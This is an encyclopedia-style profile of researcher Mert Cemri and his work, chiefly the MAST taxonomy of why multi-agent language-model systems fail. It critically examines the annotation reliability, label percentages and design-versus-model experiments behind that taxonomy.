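# Mert Cemri: Berkeley researcher on multi-agent language model systems

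## Cemri's education, place at Berkeley and published work

Mert Cemri is a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies why systems built from language models fail and how to get better answers from them for the same amount of computation. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), on which Cemri is joint first author with Melissa Pan and Shuyi Yang, presents a taxonomy of the errors that occur when several language models work as a team. Cemri's earlier papers, from Bilkent University in Ankara, deal with legal language and how opinions form in networks.

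A large language model (LLM) is trained to predict text and can answer questions, write code and call tools such as a search engine. An agent is an LLM with a role or instructions, a record of its conversation and the ability to act, for example through tools. In a multi-agent system, several agents exchange messages under a set workflow to complete one task.

Suppose a user asks for a program that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. A manager agent turns the request into a specification, a programmer agent writes the code, and a tester agent runs the code and either approves it or sends it back. All three may be the same LLM with different instructions. The programmer's code mistakenly adds 32 before multiplying by 9/5 instead of after, so it converts 0 °C to 57.6 °F. The tester checks only that the program starts, so it approves the code and the user gets a broken converter. The execution trace,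 the full log of messages and actions from one run, contains both mistakes, while the finished program contains only the programmer's.

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to work on a problem after it has been trained. The programmer agent could write five converters instead of one, and the tester could keep whichever passed the most checks. This takes roughly five times the test-time compute for the coding step, and it helps only if good converters pass more checks than bad ones.

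### Bilkent and EPFL

Cemri's first papers list Bilkent's Department of Electrical and Electronics Engineering as his affiliation. Neither of the two below includes a degree or graduation date.

Cemri wrote *Unsupervised Simplification of Legal Texts* (2022) with Tolga Çukur and Aykut Koç, the senior authors, both also at Bilkent. The paper presents USLT, a method meant to rewrite legal English for ordinary readers. Developers often train text simplifiers on difficult sentences paired with easier versions. The three researchers knew of no such collection for law, and USLT does not need one.

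USLT first finds difficult words by comparing how often each word occurs in film subtitles, which stand in for everyday English, and in 27,000 US Supreme Court cases. A word counts as difficult if it is very rare in the subtitles or far more common in court. The program then hides all the difficult words in a sentence and has Legal-BERT, a language model trained on legal text, propose 76 replacements for each. It throws out proposals that are difficult, not real words or the wrong part of speech, and ranks the rest by a weighted score of five features, including length, everyday frequency and closeness in meaning to the original. Finally, hand-written rules split long sentences into short ones.

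In a test on 500 Supreme Court sentences, USLT's output scored as easier to read than that of four general-purpose simplifiers on two standard readability formulas. LS-BERT, which also uses a language model to propose replacements, came closest, and its gap with USLT on one formula was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). USLT scored about the same as the others on a measure of lost meaning.

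Those formulas give better scores to short sentences and short or familiar words, which the method is designed to produce. The paper's own examples suggest that the meaning suffers more than the third measure indicates. One source sentence requires a plaintiff to have lived in the state for at least a year before filing for divorce. USLT's version has one sentence about living in the state and another about filing, but it omits the word "before" and so loses the legal rule. The paper presents this as a success. A measure that compares word vectors in windows of five words is unlikely to detect the loss of one conjunction, and Cemri and colleagues did not test the output on readers.

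Cemri worked on the second paper, *Asynchronous Social Learning* (Cemri, Bordignon and colleagues, 2023), as a visiting student at the Adaptive Systems Laboratory of EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, with Ali Sayed and three other researchers there. They studied a network whose members each receive private evidence and try together to work out which of several hypotheses is true. The paper calls these members agents, but they are not LLMs. Each member updates its beliefs by a fixed formula.

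In the standard model every agent shares its belief at every step. Real networks do not work like that, and the paper opens with data on three Twitter users who went silent for varying parts of each month. The authors therefore let agents drop out at random. At step $i$, agent $k$ first updates its belief in each hypothesis $\theta$ on its new observation $\xi_{k,i}$, by Bayes' rule:

$$\psi_{k,i}(\theta) \propto L_k(\xi_{k,i}\mid\theta)\,\mu_{k,i-1}(\theta)$$

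Here $\mu_{k,i-1}$ is the agent's previous belief and $L_k$ is the probability of the observation if $\theta$ holds. The agent then takes a weighted geometric average over its neighbours $\ell$:

$$\mu_{k,i}(\theta) \propto \prod_{\ell} \psi_{\ell,i}(\theta)^{a_{\ell k,i}}$$

The new element is that the weights $a_{\ell k,i}$ now vary at random from step to step. If a neighbour is absent, its weight drops to zero and, in the simplest version, agent $k$ gives that weight to its own belief instead.

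The main theorem gives the speed at which the network learns. For a false hypothesis $\theta$ and the true one $\theta^\star$,

$$\frac{1}{i}\log\frac{\mu_{k,i}(\theta^\star)}{\mu_{k,i}(\theta)} \to \sum_{j} \pi_j d_j$$

where $d_j$ measures how well agent $j$'s evidence separates the two hypotheses and $\pi_j$ is agent $j$'s long-run influence in the network. The sum is positive as long as at least one agent can tell the two apart, so every agent's belief in the truth goes to 1 with probability one. This needs information to be able to travel, on average, between any two agents, and the random weights at different steps to be independent. Absence then affects how fast the network learns but not what it ends up believing. In a simulation with three agents, the ones that were absent more often had less influence. The authors also recovered the hidden connections of a simulated 12-agent network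 from the beliefs that its members exchanged.

The independence condition is a strong assumption to make about people, who tend to go quiet for days at a time. The Twitter data serve only as motivation, and all the tests are simulations. Sayed, Kayaalp and colleagues (2023), again including Cemri, published another paper on networks that track a changing truth. This paper is probably the published version of *Discovering Influencers in Opinion Formation over Social Graphs*, which the CSAuthors bibliography *Mert Cemri* dates to 2022.

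### Berkeley and Apple

Cemri was at Berkeley by June 2024. The papers from there list the university as an affiliation but give little other detail about Cemri's position. Cemri's arrival date, laboratory and advisor are unconfirmed, as is whether Cemri is in the doctoral programme in Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences.

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *DigiRL*, trained a single agent to operate an Android phone. The agent, a model that takes in images and text, sees screenshots and responds by tapping, swiping or typing. Earlier agents of this kind learned by copying recorded human sessions, and they got stuck when a pop-up appeared or a website had changed. DigiRL uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. It learns first from stored sessions and then from fresh attempts on up to 64 emulated phones at once.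 Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro judged whether each attempt had succeeded, with an average error of 2.8% against human judges. DigiRL reached a success rate of 67.2%, compared with 17.7% for the same model trained on human demonstrations. When the researchers froze a trained agent and tested it again some days later, its performance had already begun to fall because the websites had changed. Cemri was one of four authors who ran the paper's experiments with GPT and Gemini models.

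The March 2025 multi-agent paper also uses an LLM as a judge, to label failures in execution traces. An earlier workshop version, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?* (2025), lists Pan first and Cemri second, the reverse of their order in the March paper. Both papers include Ion Stoica, Matei Zaharia, Joseph Gonzalez and Kannan Ramchandran among their senior authors. Since then, Stoica has been Cemri's most frequent senior co-author. Both appear in the bylines of six posts, from December 2025 to March 2026, on the blog of ADRS, a Berkeley project on using AI to find better algorithms for computer systems.

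Cemri has also interned at Apple, and two papers from late 2025 came out of work there, though neither gives the dates of the internship. One is about the cost of multi-agent systems. If every question goes to several large models for debate, the user pays for all of them every time. In *Controlling Performance and Budget of a Centralized Multi-agent LLM System*, Jin, Collins and colleagues (2025) instead put a small, cheap LLM in charge. This controller either answers a question itself or writes a query to one of three larger OpenAI models, and it can repeat this for several rounds. The prompt includes a low, medium or high budget level. In training, a correct answer earns a reward only if the total cost stays under the limit for that level. Training changes only the controller.

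The table gives accuracy and total cost on two of the four sets of mathematics problems that the authors used.

| System | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 cost | AIME 2025 accuracy | AIME 2025 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller model, untrained, alone | 70.8% | not given | 3.3% | not given |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 87.2% | $3.58 | 37.1% | $0.79 |
| o3 alone | 93.8% | $5.64 | 84.2% | $2.05 |
| Trained system, low budget | 90.0% | $4.65 | 72.5% | $1.98 |
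| Trained system, medium budget | 94.0% | $6.25 | 79.2% | $2.33 |
| Trained system, high budget | 95.8% | $5.87 | 86.7% | $2.40 |

As Jin and colleagues stress, the high-budget setting beats the best single model on all four sets, though at a somewhat higher price. The low and medium settings are less convincing. On AIME 2025, the low setting costs about 3% less than o3 but is almost 12 points less accurate, while the medium setting costs more than o3 and does worse. On MATH500, the medium setting costs more than the high one. The controller has clearly learned to treat the three budget levels differently, but on these figures a user who wanted to save money on hard problems would gain little from it.

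The other Apple paper, *COMPASS* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2025), tests single agents on planning. It contains 281 travel tasks set around US national parks, with more than 100,000 hotel offers and 67,000 flight offers. A second LLM plays the customer and may reveal its requirements gradually. The agent has to find a plan that meets every hard requirement and is also among the best on whatever the customer cares about, such as price. The researchers could check every possible combination in the database, so they knew the best answer to each task and did not need an LLM to grade the plans.

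The models met the hard requirements in 70–90% of tasks but found a near-optimal plan in only 20–60%. They usually fell short because they stopped searching too early, and rarely because they misused the tools. Models that found more options did better. Letting the agent write its own search code raised the share of tasks in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 found a plan in the top tenth from 57% to 66%. The simulated customer may have caused a few of the failures, since human reviewers found factual errors in 6.1% of its replies.

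Several of Cemri's other recent papers are about searching more widely or efficiently. *SPECS* (2025) aims to make test-time compute faster, and *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) argues for using LLMs to discover algorithms for computer systems. In *AdaEvolve*, Cemri, Agrawal and colleagues developed a search method that shifts its effort as progress slows. Liu, Cemri and colleagues released *SkyDiscover*, a software framework for such searches, in March 2026. Its conference listing still gives Cemri's affiliation as Berkeley.

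### Main papers by date

| Date | Paper | Cemri's place among the authors |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | *Unsupervised Simplification of Legal Texts* | First of 3 |
| 2023 | *Asynchronous Social Learning* | First of 5 |
| June 2024 | *DigiRL* | Third of 7 |
| March 2025 | *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* | Joint first of 13, with Pan and Yang |
| June 2025 | *SPECS* | Co-author |
| October 2025 | *Barbarians at the Gate* | Co-author |
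| October 2025 | *COMPASS* | Eighth of 11 |
| November 2025 | *Controlling Performance and Budget of a Centralized Multi-agent LLM System* | Fourth of 13 |
| 2026 | *AdaEvolve* | Joint first of 12, with Shubham Agarwal |
| 2026 | *SkyDiscover* | Second of 17 |

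## How the taxonomy of multi-agent failures was built

Cemri and colleagues built the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) to help developers see what went wrong when a team of agents fails, since a benchmark score measures only how often it fails. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, they read execution traces and sorted the errors into 14 failure modes in three categories. Each failure mode is a defined, recurring pattern of error that a reader can label in a trace.

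### From traces to definitions

Cemri and colleagues began with about 150 traces from five frameworks, at least 30 from each. ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate software companies, with agents in roles such as chief executive and programmer. In HyperAgent, a planner directs agents that navigate, edit and run code. In AppWorld, a supervisor directs agents that each operate one app, such as Gmail or Spotify. AG2 is a toolkit for building agents, and they used it to solve school mathematics problems. They gave each system the kind of task it was designed for, to avoid creating failures with artificially hard problems.

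Six experts read the traces using grounded theory, a method in which researchers build categories from their material instead of starting with a list. They wrote a short description of each problem they noticed and compared it with earlier ones. They stopped when they found nothing new in further traces, then grouped related descriptions into failure modes and the modes into categories.

The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and each expert spent a little over 20 hours on annotation. Even if no two experts read the same trace, that comes to about 48 minutes per trace, or some 300 lines a minute, so they must have skimmed much of the text.

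Cemri and his colleagues deliberately limited MAST to errors that affect correctness, so it leaves out inefficiency. In one AppWorld run, for example, two agents took ten rounds of conversation to fetch ten songs that the Spotify agent could have fetched all at once. This wastes time and money but doesn't make the answer wrong. They also excluded faults that a single LLM call can produce, such as repeated text.

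Three annotators then tested whether they could apply the definitions consistently. In each of three rounds they independently labelled five traces, marking every failure mode as present or absent. The authors measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of decisions on which the two agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

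In the first round, the annotators' average kappa was only 0.24. They split, merged, reworded and dropped failure modes until they agreed on all five traces. They then scored 0.92 on five new traces and 0.84 on five more, and the paper's headline figure of 0.88 is the mean of those two scores. That figure comes from ten traces labeled by three people who had just spent hours settling the definitions together. They understood the taxonomy in the same way, but an outsider with only the written definitions might interpret it differently.

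Cemri and colleagues also had annotators label traces from two frameworks that were not used to develop the taxonomy, and did not change the taxonomy afterwards. OpenManus was tested on multiple-choice exam questions, and Magentic-One on questions that require browsing the web and working with files. Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.79, which is good evidence that the definitions apply beyond the first five frameworks.

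### The LLM annotator

Expert labelling is too slow for thousands of traces, so the authors gave the job to o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Their LLM annotator receives the trace, the 14 definitions and some worked examples. The examples matter a good deal:

| Annotator | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 with definitions only | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| o1 with definitions and examples | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

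Recall is the share of the experts' labels that o1 also gave, and precision is the share of o1's labels that the experts also gave. Even with examples, o1 missed almost a quarter of the failures, and about one in six of its labels was wrong.

An accuracy of 94% sounds better than that because most failure modes are absent from most traces. The kappa formula shows how much this matters. Setting $\kappa = 0.77$ and $p_o = 0.94$ gives

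$$p_e = \frac{0.94 - 0.77}{1 - 0.77} \approx 0.74$$

So chance alone would produce 74% agreement, and the annotator gained 20 of the remaining 26 percentage points. The recall and precision figures imply that a given failure mode was present in roughly 16% of cases, so an annotator that never reported any failure would have been right about 84% of the time but would have had a kappa of zero.

The test was also small. The March 2025 version gives its size as ten traces in one passage, but another passage refers to the third round of human labelling, which had five. With 14 failure modes to check per trace, o1 made 70 to 140 yes-or-no decisions and had only a dozen or two actual failures to find. A handful of different decisions would change its recall noticeably.

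The researchers judged this reliable enough and used o1 to label the rest. The experts had read the original 150 traces before the definitions were final, so even the first published percentages come mostly from o1's labels. The full collection, MAST-Data, has 1,642 labelled traces from seven frameworks running on models from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama families.

### The 14 failure modes

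The percentages changed through 2025, though the definitions stayed much the same. The table compares the March version, based on 151 traces from five frameworks, with the April version, based on about 200 traces from seven.

| Failure mode | What happens | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System design** | | **37.2%** | **41.8%** |
| Disobey task specification | The system breaks a requirement of the task | 15.2% | 11.0% |
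| Disobey role specification | An agent oversteps or neglects its role | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| Step repetition | Agents redo finished steps | 11.5% | 17.1% |
| Loss of conversation history | An agent loses earlier context | 2.4% | 3.3% |
| Unaware of termination conditions | Agents do not recognise that they should stop | 6.5% | 9.8% |
| **Inter-agent misalignment** | | **31.4%** | **36.9%** |
| Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts unexpectedly | 5.5% | 2.3% |
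| Fail to ask for clarification | An agent acts on a wrong assumption instead of asking | 2.1% | 11.6% |
| Task derailment | Agents drift away from the goal | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Information withholding | An agent does not pass on something that another needs | 6.0% | 1.7% |
| Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another has told it | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's action contradicts its stated reasoning | 7.6% | 14.0% |
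| **Task verification** | | **31.4%** | **21.3%** |
| Premature termination | The run ends before the task is complete | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result, or the check is too shallow | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Incorrect verification | A check takes place but reaches the wrong verdict | 13.6% | 6.7% |

One of the system design cases comes from ChatDev. The researchers asked it for a standard Wordle game with a daily five-letter word, and it wrote one with a small, fixed list of words. They then explicitly ruled out a fixed word bank and asked for a new random word each day, but the next program still had a fixed list, along with some new bugs. They concluded that clearer user instructions were not enough, which they take as evidence for their wider claim about system design.

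The paper illustrates inter-agent misalignment with a case from AppWorld in which a supervisor agent told a phone agent to log in with an email address as the username. The phone agent read in the app's documentation that the username was a phone number, but tried the email address anyway. When the login failed, it reported only that the credentials were wrong. The supervisor did not ask for details, and after several more attempts it marked the task as failed. The paper uses this as its example of information withholding, but the supervisor also failed to ask for clarification, and the phone agent acted against what it had just read. The paper acknowledges that modes with similar symptoms are hard to tell apart. Some pairs have correlations as high as 0.63, and an LLM annotator may confuse them.

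The example of a verification failure is a chess program, again from ChatDev. It passed every round of review but accepted illegal moves, because the reviewing agent checked only things such as whether the code compiled and had comments. Cemri and his coauthors label this as incomplete verification. They also argue that when a verifier misses an earlier error, MAST should attribute the failure to its origin. That is hard to do here because the bug began with the programmer agent, and MAST has no mode for an ordinary programming mistake. The closest is disobeying the task specification.

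### What the percentages count

The percentages in each version add up to about 100. The NeurIPS version has roughly 44% for system design, 32% for inter-agent misalignment and 24% for verification. These look like shares of all the labels rather than shares of traces. A trace can have several labels, so shares of traces would have no reason to add up to 100.

The March figures support this. Each is a whole number divided by 382. Disobeying the task specification, for example, is 58 out of 382, and disobeying the role specification is 6 out of 382. The 151 traces therefore received 382 labels, or about 2.5 each. If o1 gave each label at most once per trace, the system broke a task requirement in 38% of the traces, far more than a reader might assume from the published 15.2%.

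The April figures also fit a total of 601 labels, and some are based on very few labels. The 0.2% for ignoring another agent's input is a single label, down from 18 in March. Labels for failing to ask for clarification rose from 8 to 70. The collection grew between the two versions, and adding traces cannot turn 18 labels into one, so the researchers must have replaced or relabelled some of the original traces. They probably reran some of the systems, since MetaGPT's success rate on the same set of programming tasks fell from 66% to 40%. These rankings are not a reliable guide to which failures are most common in general.

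The taxonomy had settled by March. Pan and colleagues had presented an earlier version at an ICLR 2025 workshop on building trust in language models. Based on the work of four annotators, it had 18 failure modes in four categories: ambiguous specifications, organisational breakdowns, conflict and poor coordination between agents, and weak verification. The March version cut these to 14 modes in three categories and used the name MASFT. Its method diagram still shows a draft with 15 modes, including "disruptive backtracking", which is not in the final list. The name changed to MAST in April. An intermediate NeurIPS abstract called the dataset MAD and gave its size as more than 1,000 traces. The final version renamed and enlarged the dataset.

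The first category also changed its name twice, from "specification and system design failures" in March to "specification issues" in April and "system design issues" at NeurIPS. It had the same five modes in March and April. Step repetition could come from a weak model as easily as from a bad design, so labeling a trace "system design" is partly an interpretation.

The failure rates in the paper range from 41% for AG2 on olympiad mathematics to 86.7% for AppWorld. They are now out of date, because much stronger models have replaced the underlying GPT-4o and Claude 3. Cemri and colleagues also tested each framework on a different benchmark, so the rates can't be used to rank the frameworks.

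### Which mistake caused the failure?

MAST labels the errors in a trace without singling out the one that mattered, and Cemri and colleagues found failure modes in successful runs too. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, set out to find the agent and the step responsible. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if a run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the run that results from correcting the mistake that agent $i$ made at step $t$. The mistake is decisive if

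$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

If a run has several decisive mistakes, the earliest one counts as the cause of the failure. In the temperature converter example, correcting either the programmer's arithmetic or the tester's shallow check would have made the run succeed, so the programmer's mistake at the coding step counts as the cause. MAST would more readily identify the tester's mistake.

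A weakness of the definition is its assumption that correcting the mistake also makes the later steps correct. Taken literally, that would make a harmless early slip decisive, since correcting it would also remove the later fatal error. In practice, three experts read the logs and used their judgement to choose the most serious mistake. They spent between 23 and 31 hours each and were unsure about 15–30% of their answers. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) repeated the exercise on other traces and measured how far three annotators agreed before any discussion. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step.

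Zhang and colleagues' dataset has 184 failures from 127 systems, most of which were generated automatically for a single question. The researchers tested three ways of using GPT-4o to identify the agent and step responsible for each failure. GPT-4o either read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the error. Reading the whole log was best for identifying the agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Going step by step was best for identifying the exact step, but was only 14.2% accurate, compared with an average of about 11.6% for random guessing. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy fell to nearly zero for all three methods. Using o1 or DeepSeek R1 instead did not reliably help.

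These models are also old, so their low scores should not be taken as a limit on current ones. The more lasting result is that, on the logs from Magentic-One, all three methods correctly identified the agent that was most often to blame, despite many errors on individual runs. MAST's annotator could likewise give a developer a useful overall profile even if its labels are often wrong about individual traces. This works only if the errors do not consistently favour some failure modes over others, which a test on five or ten traces cannot establish.

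### Later use and tests of the labels

Cemri and Pan have since worked with IBM to apply MAST to ITBench, a benchmark in which agents investigate computer outages, query logs and issue commands to servers. In a December post, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) described how they used MAST's labels to replace a single success rate with a profile of what went wrong. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench and MAST* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026), published in February, gives a further account.

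Other researchers have used the taxonomy on their own systems. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of agents that can consult a stronger model, gives each failed run one primary MAST label and any number of secondary ones. It reports 87.5% exact agreement on the primary label. This is arguably more impressive than the original 94%, because the labeller has to choose one of 14 modes and gets no credit for ruling out the obviously absent ones. On software repair tasks, agents often ignored the stronger model's advice when something else decided when they should consult it. That failure mode received only one of 601 labels in April 2025, so a failure that is rare in one set of systems can be common in another. The study uses the labels to describe failed runs and does not infer causes from them.

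People outside the original team have agreed less closely. For *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators with software backgrounds sorted failures into four categories derived from MAST. Their agreement on the main category was 0.62 on Fleiss' kappa, a related measure for more than two labellers. The task differed from the original one, so this figure is not directly comparable with 0.88.

LLM annotators raise similar doubts, though the evidence comes from other sets of labels. In *MAESTRO* (2026), several LLM judges given the same outputs and failure definitions disagreed about the detailed cause. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested models on whole transcripts of debates between agents. The models sometimes recognised broad types of error but did badly on specific ones, especially when judging whether a later message had repaired an earlier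 mistake. An LLM reviewer did better in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), which builds a taxonomy from research literature and problems recorded on GitHub. The reviewer's kappa with human labels for the type of failure was 0.72 on the literature and 0.81 on the GitHub cases. However, LLMs had also helped to propose candidate labels, so the human and LLM labels may not have been fully independent.

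One possible remedy is to derive the failure codes from the traces. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) presents AdaMAST, which does this. A panel of LLM annotators reached a kappa of 0.68 against experts with 29 AdaMAST codes, and 0.52 with TRAIL, a human-written taxonomy of 20 categories. The researchers had to merge both sets of codes into three broad areas to compare them, so the gain may not extend to detailed labels. TRAIL's score is also not evidence about MAST's.

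Cemri and colleagues never claimed that MAST included every kind of failure. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different people and keep their own private records. Some of the failures it describes are not in MAST, because they can arise only when agents work for different people or have private information. Its scheme leaves out three of MAST's failures (loss of conversation history, conversation reset and step repetition) because they can occur only when agents share a process.

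## The argument that system design causes the failures

MAST's labels don't identify the cause of a failure. A tester agent that approves broken code may be using a weak model, or its instructions may never have told it to run the program. Cemri and colleagues argue that many of the errors in their traces come from the roles people give the agents, the order of work, what the agents tell each other and who checks the result. Changing this setup can make a system succeed more often with the same LLM, so better models alone will not remove all the failures.

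They offer that last step as a conjecture and support it with an analogy. Organisations of highly capable people can still fail disastrously if they are badly structured, as the sociologist Charles Perrow argued about industrial accidents. The 2025 paper *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* extends the comparison by applying research on how firms grow to the question of when adding another agent is worthwhile.

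The analogy with human organisations is weakest in explaining why work should be divided. Companies divide work because one person has too little time and knowledge to do it all. In a system like ChatDev, the manager, programmer and tester may all be the same LLM, which could often do the whole job without passing information between agents. The first design decision is therefore whether to use more than one agent.

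Cemri and colleagues also doubt that better message formats will fix poor communication. The Model Context Protocol standardises how models connect to tools and data, and Agent2Agent standardises messages between agents. In the failed AppWorld login, though, the phone agent could send messages but left out the crucial fact. They attribute this to a lack of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and need to know. They expect the remedy to include training models in this ability as well as structuring messages better, which implies that the model is responsible for a good part of the problem.

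The authors' advice on checking is more purely about design. They want checks at several levels, including checks that the program does what the user asked and that it agrees with outside knowledge, such as the rules that ChatDev's chess program broke. They want these checks during the work as well as at the end.

Cemri seems to have made the argument only with co-authors, with no known solo talk, interview or post on it. Outside coverage, such as *More Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, is about the joint paper.

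### Changing the design and keeping the model

Counting labels cannot show that system design causes the failures, because Cemri and coauthors looked for patterns that better design could fix and left out errors that a single LLM call can produce. A collection gathered this way will contain many failures labeled as design failures, whatever caused them. The experiments in which they changed a system but kept its model are a better test, because success rates do not depend on how anyone labels the traces.

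They tried two changes on ChatDev. First, they rewrote the agents' role prompts. The product officer had sometimes ended a discussion with the chief executive before they had covered all the user's requirements, so the new prompts let only the superior agent close a conversation. The prompts also told the reviewer to look for unusual cases specific to the task. Second, they changed the workflow. ChatDev normally goes through its phases once, in a fixed order. The new version could loop back for more work until the technology officer confirmed that the programmer had dealt with every review comment, or until it reached a maximum number of rounds.

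The other system was AG2, which they tested on 200 school mathematics problems from GSM-Plus. AG2 started with a student agent and an assistant that could run Python. One change gave the agents a clearer prompt with a section on verifying the answer, and the other replaced the pair with a problem solver, a coder and a verifier.

| System and tasks | Original | New prompts | New workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
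| ChatDev, 32 programming tasks | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, HumanEval (short Python problems) | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4, GSM-Plus | 84.75% | 89.75% | 85.50% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, GSM-Plus | 84.25% | 89.00% | 88.83% |

The paper's headline gains of 9.4 and 15.6 are the percentage-point figures in the first row. The main text contains two explanations for the 9.4-point gain, clearer roles in one place and a workflow change in another. The appendices show that it came from the role prompts, although a rule about who may end a conversation alters the workflow slightly. The 15.6-point gain came from the new loop.

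ChatDev's successes rose from 8 of 32 tasks to 11 and then 13, gains of three and five tasks over the original. In the case most favorable to the new workflow, it solved five tasks the original had failed and lost none. If the change made no difference, each of those five results could as easily have gone the other way, and all five would point in the same direction one time in 16. For the gain of three tasks, the figure is one in four. Neither meets the usual standard of one in 20. If we treat the two sets of 32 results as separate samples, the 95% confidence interval for the larger gain runs from about −7 to +38 percentage points, so the results are consistent with either a small loss or a large improvement.

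The baseline is also uncertain. Elsewhere, Cemri and colleagues report that unmodified ChatDev scored 33.3% on a set of tasks with the same name, almost as high as the 34.4% they got with the new prompts. The set must have changed, though, because 33.3% cannot be a score out of 32.

The AG2 results are stronger evidence, because the authors used more problems and ran each version six times. A better prompt raised accuracy by about five points with either model, or ten more correct answers out of 200. The new team of three helped only with GPT-4o, since its gain with GPT-4 was under a point and not statistically significant (p = 0.4).

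So the second premise, that people can get more out of the same model by setting it up better, holds at least for prompts. The case for reorganising the team is weaker, because the same reorganisation worked with one model and not with another. This suggests that a good structure helps only if the model can use it.

Even the best version of ChatDev failed on 19 of the 32 tasks. Cemri and coauthors take this as a sign that such systems need deeper design changes, but it could just as well mean that they needed a better model. Running the original and modified versions again with a much stronger model would have tested this directly by showing which failures remained.

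The paper comes closest to this by comparing GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet inside MetaGPT. GPT-4o made fewer errors, including fewer in MAST's system design category. If replacing the model reduces "system design" failures, the category's name cannot be taken to identify their cause. A second comparison kept the model and changed the framework. MetaGPT had fewer system design and inter-agent failures than ChatDev but more verification failures, which makes sense because ChatDev has separate phases for review and testing. The two frameworks differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of those phases. The two results suggest that both the model and the design matter, but they do not show which matters more.

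### Teams against single agents

Comparisons of teams with single agents are often unfair because the team does more computation. *Multi-Agent Systems Scale Research via Parallel Agents*, a summary of Anthropic's work on a research assistant, reports that a team led by Claude Opus 4 beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal tests. On a web-browsing benchmark, however, the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) explained 80% of the variation in performance, so some of the gain credited to teamwork may come from the extra computation.

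Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to control for this. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks with the same tools and prompts, and capped teams and single agents at the same total number of steps. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In a centralised team, a lead agent hands out work and reviews it. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. Decentralised teams debate, and hybrid teams have a leader and some direct discussion. The table gives the results for centralised and independent teams, as relative changes from the single agent's score.

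| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralised team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

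Across all benchmarks and team types, the average change was −0.3%. The two software benchmarks used only 20 tasks per configuration, so their small differences mean little, but the differences on Finance Agent and PlanCraft are far too large to dismiss.

The traces explain the results well. An analyst's question splits naturally into company filings, news and the effect on operations, which three agents can research at once. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and crafts the wall. The centralised team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. Only the third had a necessary job, and the others used up steps on messages.

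This is good evidence that design matters even when the model stays the same, and it comes from a much larger experiment than the one on ChatDev. But every type of team did worse than the single agent on PlanCraft, including the best, a hybrid team that scored 34.6%. A developer who responded to those failures by adding a clearer hierarchy or another reviewer would be working on the wrong problem. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) similarly advises developers to start with the simplest pattern that could work.

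The evidence on checking is less clear. Independent teams multiplied errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times, by an estimate based on tokens in the traces. This seems to support having a leader review the work, but the measure no longer had a detectable relation to success once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams (p = 0.66).

More capable models did better under every arrangement. The researchers also found that teams helped less when a single agent was already good at the task, and they estimated that extra agents start to do harm once a single agent scores about 45%. If that is right, better models will make many teams unnecessary, and those teams' coordination failures will disappear too. Cemri and colleagues don't consider this possibility in their conjecture.

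The general tendency is more believable than the 45% figure, which deserves little weight. The figure comes from dividing the coefficient for the number of agents by another coefficient in a statistical model, and the first coefficient is not distinguishable from zero (p = 0.49). The benchmark results do not fit the threshold closely either. Decentralised teams gained 5.6% on WorkBench, where the single agent was well above the threshold, and centralised teams lost a lot on Terminal-Bench, where the single agent was below it.

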